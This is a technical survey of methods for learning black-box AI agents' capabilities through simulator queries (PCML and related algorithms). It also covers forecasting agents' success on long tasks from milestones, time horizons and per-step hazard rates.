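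## Questioning a black-box agent to learn what it can do

SkillWrapper starts from a list of named skills, but many agents come without one. A program that plays a video game has only its keystrokes, and a language model that controls a robot will attempt whatever someone types. Researchers at Arizona State University have developed methods that find out what such an agent can do by giving it tasks in a simulator and recording what happens. These methods need a person to supply the vocabulary, whereas SkillWrapper generates its own. The group's 2025 algorithm, PCML, can also model one request as having many possible outcomes, so it can describe an agent even when its skills combine badly.

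### Keystrokes and capabilities

In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma and colleagues use a game based on *The Legend of Zelda* in which the player, Link, must defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and escape through a door. Nobody could tell from a list of the agent's keystrokes whether it can defeat Ganon, because that depends on how the agent chooses them. The paper calls the keystrokes "actions" and the behaviours the agent can produce with them "capabilities". A software update can change an agent's capabilities without changing its keystrokes.

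The method first collects candidates:

1. The agent receives random tasks, each with a starting state and a goal state, and the system records every state along the way.
2. The system translates these states into the user's vocabulary, which contains facts such as alive(ganon). Many different screens look the same in this vocabulary, so the system removes the repeats.
3. Each remaining change from one symbolic state to the next becomes a candidate capability. If Ganon is alive in one state and not in the next, the facts that changed are a first draft of the effects of "defeat Ganon".
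4. The system replaces particular objects and places with placeholders and merges candidates that then match.

A few recordings cannot show whether a capability required a fact to be true or the fact just happened to be true. For each capability and each predicate, the precondition might require the predicate to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. The system takes two of these versions at a time and searches for a starting state and a sequence of capabilities for which they predict different outcomes.

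The agent has no command for "defeat Ganon", so the system cannot order it to run a sequence of such actions. Instead, the system works out which state each step should lead to and tells the agent to get from one state to the next. This "reachability query" returns only whether the agent arrived. For example, to find out whether Ganon must be alive or dead beforehand, the system starts the agent beside a living Ganon and sets the same scene without him as the goal. If the agent succeeds, the system discards the version of the action in which Ganon must already be dead.

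The number of possible models grows exponentially with the number of predicates and capabilities, so the system cannot test them one by one. *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2024) explains that the system instead compares partial models, in which some entries are undecided. When a partial model makes a wrong prediction, the system can discard it and every complete model that fills in those entries.

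### Local connectivity and realizability

Verma and colleagues call a capability realizable if, from every low-level state that satisfies its precondition, some sequence of actions leads to the predicted result. If $f$ translates low-level states into symbolic ones, this means that for every $s$ whose symbolic state satisfies the precondition of capability $c$, there are actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ such that

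$$f(a_n(\dots a_1(s))) = c(f(s))$$

When every capability is realizable, any plan in the model can be filled in step by step, no matter where the previous step ended, as with downward refinement.

They prove that the models they learn are realizable if the world is deterministic, the vocabulary can express a correct model, and the abstraction has "local connectivity", which means that the agent can get from any low-level state to any other that the vocabulary describes the same way. In the Zelda game, Link has to face Ganon to defeat him. No predicate records which way Link is facing, but this omission is harmless as long as he can turn around.

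Local connectivity removes much of the difficulty with chained starts. A robot that holds a cup by the rim satisfies the condition if it can always switch to a side grip, for example by putting the cup down and grasping it again. A bad grip then requires extra moves but never makes the plan fail. The condition fails if a skill does something irreversible that the vocabulary doesn't record, such as cracking the cup.

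The definition also has a gap that matters for trained agents, because it requires only that a suitable sequence of actions exists. An agent that searches every possibility will find that sequence, but a neural policy might not. For example, π0.5 never found a way around the open drawer, though there may not have been one.

### Hand-coded players and human readers

The experiments used agents for which this gap is small. The agents played four simple games using either hand-written policies or A*, a standard search algorithm, so none had learned its behaviour. The hand-coded agents usually needed more queries than the A* agents because many of the tasks did not fit their fixed policies. The researchers measured the number of queries and the time per query, so the support for the descriptions' accuracy comes mainly from the theorems.

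Verma and colleagues ran a user study to test whether people could understand the descriptions. They recruited 108 people online and used 84 of the responses, 41 from people who had read about the keystrokes and 43 from people who had read about six learned capabilities. Each of the five questions showed two pictures of the game and asked which sequence would lead from the first to the second. The capability group answered faster on every question and got more answers right.

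This is good evidence that the descriptions are readable. But the two groups chose from different sets of answers. A route is presumably shorter when written as capabilities than as keystrokes, which would explain some of the difference in speed. The questions were also about ways to reach a goal, so they didn't test whether readers could tell when the agent would fail.

### Random outcomes

The 2022 method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) drops that assumption. Its algorithm, QACE, needs a list of the capabilities' names. In one example, a café robot uses a capability called pick-item when it is beside the item with an empty arm and a charged battery. It picks up the item 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the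 time and does nothing 10% of the time.

When an action's outcome varies, a fixed sequence of commands can become unsuitable partway through. Each QACE query is therefore a policy that specifies what to do in each state, and the agent runs it several times. QACE first learns which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities by counting how often each occurs.

QACE's test agents were planning systems in simulation, including the café robot. QACE learned from a single problem with at most seven objects, and its models remained accurate on problems with more objects, so one general description of each capability was enough for these agents. It needed at most 4% as many samples as one version of GLIB, an earlier exploration method, to reach the accuracy at which GLIB stopped improving. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023), a workshop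 paper, extended the approach to capabilities without known names.

### Agents that have changed

A correct model of an agent can go out of date when someone updates the agent or a part wears out. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery but needs a full one after an update. Its method, DAAISy, uses the old model and a short record of the agent's recent behaviour to identify which entries in the model may have changed, then queries the agent only about those.

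New abilities are easy to detect because the agent does something the old model rules out, but a lost ability leaves no such evidence. In an example from a tutorial by Srivastava and Verma (2025), *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a robot that used to drive straight from the lab to the warehouse now goes through the factory. The detour suggests that the direct route no longer works, but only if the robot always takes the shortest route it can. DAAISy therefore has to put the agent into an "optimal planning mode" to find lost abilities. Trained agents seldom have such a mode, and a language model may take a detour even when it can still take the direct route.

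The researchers tested DAAISy on six planning benchmarks, with a record of ten actions for each. On the rover benchmark, with half of the model's 402 entries changed, DAAISy needed an average of 61 queries. A method that started from scratch needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. On the smallest benchmark, with 20 entries, the averages were 6.5 and 15. DAAISy saves queries by keeping every entry that the record does not contradict, so it can miss changes. The method that starts from scratch eventually learns a completely accurate model, whereas DAAISy's model is guaranteed only to be consistent with what DAAISy has observed.

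### Capabilities as requests

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) presents PCML, a method that both discovers an agent's capabilities and models their random outcomes. The paper tests it on agents that run on language models. PCML identifies each capability by its intent, the set of facts that someone asks the agent to make true or false. For example, the intent of "put green on top of yellow" is on(green, yellow). The rest of each capability's description records what the agent does in response.

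That description is a list of rules, each with a condition and several possible outcomes:

$$\text{if } \text{cond}(r), \text{ then } \text{eff}_1 \text{ with probability } p_1,\ \dots,\ \text{eff}_k \text{ with probability } p_k$$

Suppose someone asks the kitchen robot for filled(bowl) while the full cup is on the table. The robot grasps the cup 95% of the time, and it can pour from only 70% of those grasps because the others are on the rim. The rule for this situation would list three outcomes: the bowl is full (63%), the robot is holding a full cup beside an empty bowl (32%), or nothing has changed (5%). Another rule could cover requests made when the robot is already holding the cup.

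Unlike a STRIPS precondition, a PCML condition can join alternatives with "or", and the outcomes can include side effects and mistakes. An attempt can pass through many symbolic states, so a single capability may involve several of the agent's skills. If those skills fail to chain, the model can still be correct, because it includes the failure as another outcome with its own probability.

### Making two models disagree

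PCML keeps two models of the agent. The pessimistic model contains only transitions the agent has made during testing, while the optimistic model contains every transition the data have not ruled out. Suppose the kitchen robot has filled the bowl when it was holding the cup, but nobody has asked it to fill the bowl when the cup was on the table. The optimistic model may predict a full bowl in that case, while the pessimistic model predicts no change. To find out which prediction is right, PCML needs a test that starts with the cup on the table.

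The algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes a random walk through the simulator and turns each symbolic change into a candidate intent. It then creates the same intent for other objects of the same type.
2. It builds the two models from the transitions recorded so far.
3. It searches for a policy, which chooses the next request in each symbolic state, whose results the two models predict differently.
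4. The agent follows this policy 25 times from the same starting state.
5. PCML adds the new transitions and intents to its data and rebuilds both models. The next query usually starts from a state in which the agent ended up, with a preference for states that have little data.
6. It stops when time runs out or when 20 queries in a row reveal nothing new, and returns the pessimistic model.

The search in step 3 needs a measure of disagreement. One version, PCML-E, calculates the full probability distribution over states that each model predicts, and compares the two by their total variation distance:

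$$\delta(\rho_1, \rho_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_s |\rho_1(s) - \rho_2(s)|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no state in common. Suppose the pessimistic model gives a 100% chance of no change, while the optimistic model gives a 60% chance of a full bowl and a 40% chance of no change. The distance is then 0.6.

PCML considers sequences of up to 20 requests. There are 12 ways to ask for one of four blocks to go on another, and these alone make about $4 \times 10^{21}$ sequences of that length. The algorithm therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences more often than others. In each of 1,000 simulated trials, it chooses the request $c$ with the highest value of

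$$Q(s,c) + \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,c)}}$$

where $Q$ estimates how much disagreement the request will lead to, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, $N(s,c)$ is the number of times the search chose $c$ there, and $\kappa$ is $\sqrt{2}$. Suppose that in 100 visits the search has chosen one request 80 times, with an estimate of 0.30, and another 5 times, with an estimate of 0.10. Their scores are 0.64 and 1.46, so it tries the second one next. The square root gives neglected requests another chance.

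The other version, PCML-S, follows individual sampled states instead of whole distributions. It gives the search a reward for reaching a state that is possible under one model but impossible under the other. If the real agent ends up in such a state, the model under which it is impossible must be wrong.

### What the theorems assume

Bramblett and colleagues define "sound" and "complete" for single transitions. They call a model sound if every transition it allows is actually possible. Soundness is much weaker than a guarantee that plans will work, because a model can be sound even if it gives a request a 6% chance of success.

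They prove that the pessimistic model is sound and complete with respect to the data collected so far. According to their proof, the optimistic model is complete with respect to the data, although they call it sound in the theorem. If the vocabulary can express the agent's true model, a finite set of further observations will make the two models agree. If they agree once the agent has shown every possible outcome of every capability in every state, both models are correct about what can happen. With unlimited samples, the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones.

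Agreement alone is not enough, because both models can omit an outcome that nobody has seen. An outcome with a 1% chance per attempt has a 78% chance of never occurring in 25 attempts.

The assumption about vocabulary is harder to satisfy. If no predicate distinguishes a side grip from a rim grip, PCML assigns pouring a probability that depends on how often each grip occurred during testing. Someone who always hands the robot the cup in a side grip will see pouring succeed 95% of the time, whatever the model predicts. More data from the same tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

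Even with a suitable vocabulary, there is a lot to test. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study what black-box tests can establish in general. Random samples can estimate a model's average success on a known distribution of tasks. Certifying that it follows a rule in every case is much harder, because all of its errors may be in a few cases that nobody tried. Their proof uses Boolean circuits, which compute an answer from $n$ yes-or-no inputs. To distinguish a perfect circuit from one with $M$ errors, a tester may need on the order of $2^n / M$ queries. With 1,000 errors, that is about a thousand queries for 20 inputs and a billion for 40.

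Wu and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires some known structure that links the model to its tasks. An action model with general rules would provide that structure if the agent's behavior followed those rules. PCML's assumption about vocabulary makes the number of symbolic states finite, but it doesn't let a tester infer what happens in one state from what happened in another.

### A grid walker and a tabletop robot

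Bramblett and colleagues tested PCML on several kinds of agent, all in simulation. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, moved through a 7×7 grid with locked doors, a key and deadly lava. The vocabulary recorded only which quarter of the grid the agent and the key were in. In another, Llama-3.1-8B used a system called SayCan to control a robot at a table with four blocks and a cup. The model chose from ready-made skills such as picking up and placing a particular block. The tests also included a conventional planner called LAO* and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a kitchen game.

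The learned models contained some surprising behaviour:

| Agent | Request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Go to the north-west quarter | Succeeded 10% of the time, and picked up a key and opened a door unnecessarily |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Get the blue key, in the south-west quarter | Succeeded 80% of the time from the north-west, but failed when it started near the key |
| Llama-3.1-8B robot | Put green on top of yellow | Succeeded about 6% of the time, and picked up the whole tower 40% of the time |
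| LAO* planner | Place block A | Always put it on block C if C was clear, and otherwise on B |

An engineer who wrote a STRIPS operator for going north-west would probably list only the change of position. Under the persistence assumption, the operator would then predict that the key stays where it was and the door stays shut, and any plan that relied on either could fail. The engineer would also be unlikely to guess that the agent can fetch a key from across the grid but not from nearby.

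The tabletop robot was more than six times as likely to pick up the tower as to do what it was told. One cause was its object detector, which often mistook the yellow block for the green one when they were close together. This problem would be hard to see from a general instruction to stack blocks, because it depends on two particular colours and the distance between them.

The planner could presumably have put block A on B while C was clear, so its behaviour is a preference rather than a limitation. PCML records what an agent does when asked, which may be less than what it could do. Bramblett and colleagues say that telling preferences from real constraints remains an open problem.

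These success rates apply to small models well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the method's performance is of more lasting interest. The researchers compared it with random exploration, which learned models the same way but chose sequences of 30 requests at random. PCML-S had about 60% less error than random exploration in the grid and about 20% less with the tabletop robot, and PCML-E had 60% less in the kitchen game. With the planner in a blocks world, random exploration needed 19 times as many requests to match PCML's accuracy.

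PCML had a smaller advantage with the tabletop robot because the robot's behaviour was very random. A chosen sequence is useful only if the agent usually ends up where the sequence is meant to take it. The agents whose failures most need describing may therefore be the hardest to test efficiently.

### Cases instead of rules

An earlier version of PCML learned general descriptions with placeholders for objects, as QACE does. Bramblett and colleagues report that these descriptions predicted poorly because the agents' capabilities did not generalise that way. For example, GPT-4.1-mini could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid but not from others that were connected in the same way. The final version therefore describes each request separately for each combination of objects.

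This is direct evidence against the usual kind of action model for these agents. A STRIPS operator for stacking covers any two blocks, whereas PCML needs a separate description for each of the 12 ordered pairs of four blocks. A fifth block would add eight more pairs to test. The household robot whose success at opening doors depended on the task had the same problem. Extra predicates might make a general description work, but PCML does not invent any.

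The pessimistic model predicts a change only where testing has produced one, so it generalises especially little, and in the extreme case it is a table of past results. Generalising less makes it safer in unfamiliar states, but a planner can use it only where the agent has already been.

Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, take the opposite approach. Their algorithm, OHCAM, starts with the simplest possible rules and adds conditions only when the data require them. It gives each candidate rule $h$ the score

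$$L(h) = |C_h| \log \alpha + (\text{FP}_h + \text{FN}_h) \log \epsilon$$

where $|C_h|$ is the number of conditions, FP counts the effects that the rule predicted but that did not happen, and FN counts those that happened without being predicted. Both $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ lie between 0 and 1, so conditions and errors both lower the score.

If $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, with logarithms to base 10, each condition lowers a rule's score by 2 points and each error lowers it by 1. Suppose an agent failed to fetch a key in 6 attempts from the south-west but succeeded in 20 attempts from elsewhere. A rule with no conditions scores −6, and adding "not in the south-west" raises the score to −2. This rule is short and makes predictions about states the agent has never tried, though some of those predictions may be wrong.

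OHCAM can also learn side effects on objects the command doesn't mention. In an example from the paper, wiping a plate knocks off any soda can standing on it. But OHCAM assumes that actions are deterministic and treats inconsistent results as observation errors. If a request succeeded 6 times in 100 under the same conditions, OHCAM's best rule would be that the request has no effect. It would also leave out the other outcomes, including the 40% chance of picking up the tower if that outcome is also in the minority. PCML keeps them all, but its description is much longer.

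### One transition at a time

To measure PCML's error, Bramblett and colleagues had each agent carry out 1,000 sequences of 10 to 30 requests. They then compared how often each transition occurred in reality and in the model:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(s,c,s') \in T} \left| P_{\text{agent}}(s' \mid s, c) - P_{\text{model}}(s' \mid s, c) \right|$$

Here $T$ is the set of all transitions that appeared in either, and each probability is an observed frequency. Before scoring the models, the researchers removed the rules under which a request never achieved its intent. The score is therefore weak evidence about how well PCML predicts outright failure.

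The formula also scores each transition separately, so a model can get a perfect score and still make wrong forecasts for whole plans. Suppose the kitchen robot starts 1,000 test runs holding a full cup, by the side in 700 runs and by the rim in 300. It tries to pour, and tries once more if the first attempt fails without spilling anything. Pouring works 95% of the time from a side grip and never from a rim grip, so the first attempt succeeds in 665 runs and the second in about 33 of the remaining 335. In total, the robot succeeds in 698 of 1,335 attempts.

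A model with no predicate for the grip would have zero error if it gave pouring a 52% chance of success. It would then predict a 52% success rate for a plan that pours once, but the true rate is 66.5%. For a plan that allows a second try, it would predict 77%, but the true rate is 70%. The model treats each attempt as independent, whereas a robot that fails with a rim grip will fail again.

If the vocabulary left nothing out, errors would accumulate more predictably. A model whose total variation distance from the truth was at most 0.02 at every step would predict the final state of a 15-step plan with an error of at most 0.30. But that calculation requires a limit on the error in every state, which PCML's score doesn't provide because it is an average.

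The most direct way to test a learned model is to make plans with it and see whether they work. Jewett and colleagues did this with OHCAM on six planning benchmarks, where its models solved substantially more tasks than those of earlier methods. The PCML experiments did not include this test. They show that PCML can learn how an agent responds to single requests, but not how well the model predicts the agent's responses to a long sequence of requests.

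## Predicting success on long tasks from success on their parts

Evaluators of language-model agents often cannot test a long task directly, because it would take a person weeks or because the agent completes it too rarely for them to estimate a success rate. Instead, they extrapolate from smaller measurements. Some multiply the success rates of a task's stages, some fit a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, and some start from the accuracy of a single step. Each method relies on a form of the product rule, whose forecasts can be too high or too low.

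### Multiplying milestones

Mary Phuong and colleagues introduced the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), to estimate small chances that an agent could complete a dangerous task. An evaluator divides the task into ordered milestones, starts the agent at each one as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1) \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$$

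Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each one 10% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts, so 400 full attempts would produce no successes 96% of the time. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at each milestone, the agent passes each about ten times. Multiplying the four measured pass rates gives an estimate of the whole-task success rate with a standard error of about 64% of the true value, which is crude but enough to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100.

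The formula is exact if the agent must pass every milestone and each test starts where the agent's own work would have left it. Phuong and colleagues instead started each test from a human-written "golden" solution to the earlier milestones. Because these are clean starts, their version is the product rule, which can fail as it did for the chained robot skills.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method with chained starts. They saved the states in which the agent had passed one milestone and started attempts at the next milestone from randomly chosen saved states. They picked ten tasks in which each stage depends on the one before, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks, with 100 full attempts per task and 100 attempts per milestone.

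The forecasts were good when a full attempt counted as a success only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone in the right order. The true success rate fell outside the forecast's 97.5% confidence interval for just one task. When only the final answer counted, as it usually does in practice, the forecasts were too low, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

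The method underestimates success because it counts only one route. An agent can solve a crossword in many orders, but a milestone test prescribes one. If the prescribed route works 20% of the time, and an agent that fails on it finds another way 25% of the time, the true success rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 40%, but the milestone estimate is 20%. In a test of dangerous capabilities, underestimating is the worse error. Golden solutions could push the estimate up, an effect Højmark and colleagues did not measure.

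Phuong and colleagues had a second method for milestones the agent never passes. An expert reads several possible next steps, ordered from most to least probable according to the model, and picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks number $i$ on the list, the method divides the forecast by $i(i+1)$, so even the top suggestion halves it. A ten-step task on which the expert accepts the top suggestion every time therefore gets a forecast of 1 in 1,024, although the agent might have completed it without help. Højmark and colleagues found that these forecasts were consistently too low and had little correlation with the true success rates.

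### When the agent fails every milestone

If an agent fails every attempt at every milestone, its estimated chance of success is zero, but its true chance may not be. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much such a record can rule out, and gives the example of an agent that fails ten attempts at each of four milestones.

If the agent's true success rate were 8.8% at each milestone, it would still fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time. The record therefore cannot exclude that rate at 97.5% confidence. At 8.8%, an uninterrupted run through all four milestones has a chance of about 0.006%, but an agent in the world may try many times. How much that helps depends on what a failure costs it. With a small success rate $p$, $k$ milestones and $B$ attempts, the chance of completing the task is approximately

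$$B p^k \ \text{ if a failure erases everything,} \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \ \text{ if the agent keeps its progress.}$$

An attempt here means one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent in the example back to the beginning, the record guarantees that its chance of success is below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the record guarantees this for only up to 10 attempts. An agent that can save its files between attempts is closer to the second case.

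The guarantee also requires that, at any point and after any history, the agent does no better in deployment than it did from the prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say the test does not check it. In one of their examples, a hidden condition set at the start of each campaign makes either every attempt in it succeed or every attempt fail. If attempts succeed in 10% of campaigns, testing either of two milestones from a fresh start gives a success rate of 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but the agent completes both milestones in 10% of campaigns. The well-lit and dim kitchens produced a negative composition gap in the same way.

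### A half-life for agents

A milestone test needs someone to divide up the task. Another approach is to measure only how success changes with task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

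Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation of why success falls with length. Suppose the agent has the same small chance of failing during each minute of human work, given that it has not failed yet. If this chance is $\lambda$ per minute and $S(t)$ is the probability of completing a task of $t$ minutes, then over a very short extra time $dt$

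$$S(t + dt) = S(t)(1 - \lambda\, dt), \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{dS}{dt} = -\lambda S \quad \text{and} \quad S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

This is the survival curve of a radioactive atom. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the curve can also be written $S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$, so the horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The curve applies the product rule to minutes instead of skills, and it gives the same forecast for an hour-long task whether the task is divided into six parts or sixty.

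The model fixes the ratio between an agent's two horizons. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 and to 0.5 gives

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

If the hazard is constant, a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, though, METR's 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. For GPT-5, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that METR's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard predicts 44 minutes at 80%.

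Human success rates depart much further from the exponential curve. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. The curve halves the rate every hour and a half, which gives $2^{-8}$, or 0.4%, at 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25%, but that comes from halving the rate each time the length doubles. The gap may arise because people are better at repairing their mistakes, or because the figures combine people of very different ability.

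In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by another researcher's fit of a Weibull curve, which has one extra parameter:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

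*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different reading, in which a longer task is simply a harder opponent. The Bradley–Terry model is the one behind chess ratings. In its simplest form, an agent of strength $h$ beats a task of length $t$ with probability $h/(h+t)$, and nothing in the formula requires the task to have parts. The three curves make these forecasts for an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon:

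| Curve | 80% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 6% | 2 minutes |
| Bradley–Terry | 34 minutes | 20% | 83 seconds |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 20% | 7 seconds |

The Bradley–Terry and Weibull curves agree on long tasks but differ by a factor of 12 on the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability. Ord reports a factor of 20 between the Weibull curve and METR's own, and concludes that these horizons are deeply uncertain. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

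There may be no single correct curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty varies with the time a task takes humans, without assuming the shape of the relationship. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. If the hazard were constant, a 30-minute task would instead have 15 times the cumulative hazard of a 2-minute one.

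### METR's recent horizons

Horizons have grown so quickly that METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure them. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of how long horizons take to double changed only from 195.8 to 196.5 days. The horizons of individual models are less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

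The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis including the uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

These horizons are also little help in predicting success on chains of unrelated errands. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because someone could split them among many workers. In its long tasks, such as debugging a complex system, each stage depends on what the agent has already found out.

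### Uneven tasks look like improving agents

A falling hazard suggests that agents become more reliable as they work. It can also arise when no agent changes at all. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.99 at every step, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.81. The average rate is 0.90, so the product rule forecasts $0.90^{10}$, or 35%, for ten steps. The true rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.99^{10}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.81^{10}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.904) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.122) \approx 51\%.$$

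The agent fails at the first step in 10% of attempts. Of the attempts that reach the tenth step, only 3.5% fail there, because most of the attempts that get that far are at easy tasks. An evaluator who saw only the combined results would think the agent had become more reliable as it worked.

Differences in step success rates between tasks raise overall success above the forecast from the average rate, while differences between the steps of one task lower it. If every task had five steps at 0.99 and five at 0.81, the average would still be 0.90, but the agent would succeed 33% of the time, slightly below the forecast of 0.90^10, or about 35%.

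Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that whenever a curve of the type METR fits has an 80% horizon less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the same curve could come from tasks whose hazards fall, stay constant or rise. We therefore cannot infer from the estimates of $k$ around 0.6 that hazards fall within a task.

In repeated runs on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. With the split METR reported, and an average success rate of 50% in the mixed group, both runs would succeed at least 42% of the time.

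Zhao used this kind of agreement between runs to estimate the hazard within tasks. In METR's older data, the hazard appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models, the opposite of Ord's revised view. In the newer data, it appeared to rise for three of the five models that had enough runs in separate batches, but the evidence for a rise disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. All these estimates assume that the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task with the same content.

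### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested that assumption with chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplies its last result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. The 24-step version of a chain is the first half of the 48-step version, so only the length differs. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

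If the second half of a 48-step chain were as easy as the first half on its own, the product rule would give a success rate of 0.87 × 0.87, or 76%. Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of the runs got all 48 steps right. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, could handle longer chains, so Zhao compared its results on 48 and 96 steps. Its success on the steps common to both lengths was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer chains.

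Longer lists in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens, far too few to count as a long context. They also made the model write more, so the drop may come from reasoning for longer rather than from searching a longer list. The web agents whose accuracy per component fell on longer tasks had a similar problem.

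When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, errors returned to the level of a short task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, by giving each step to a separate agent. The error rate per step stays nearly the same as the number of disks grows, so a random sample of steps is enough to estimate the success of a full run. The puzzle suits this method because the next agent needs only the positions of the disks, as in a STRIPS model with a complete vocabulary. Few jobs have a current state that can be described so briefly and completely.

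### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues, who had models keep a running total, began with the product rule in its simplest form. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If the target is a 50% chance of completing the whole task, a step accuracy of 99% gives an achievable length of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a short test multiplies the achievable length by ten, so agents can improve quickly on long tasks while their scores on short tests barely change.

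The formula assumes that accuracy on each turn stays constant, but in the experiment it fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free record, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, although those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Each increase in the share of errors lowered accuracy further, even for the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

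Earlier mistakes in the record did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that did not reason, deleting the old answers also helped, while asking them to check their own work helped only partly. Reasoning does not remove every effect of length, however, because Zhao's models reasoned and still did worse on the same steps when the chain was longer.

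Contagion, where one mistake makes later ones more likely, does not change the chance of a flawless run. It does lower the chance of success on a task that can be completed despite a mistake. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent gets each right 95% of the time and can make one mistake and still succeed. If errors are independent, the agent succeeds 91% of the time. If one mistake lowers its accuracy to 80% for the remaining steps, it succeeds 76% of the time.

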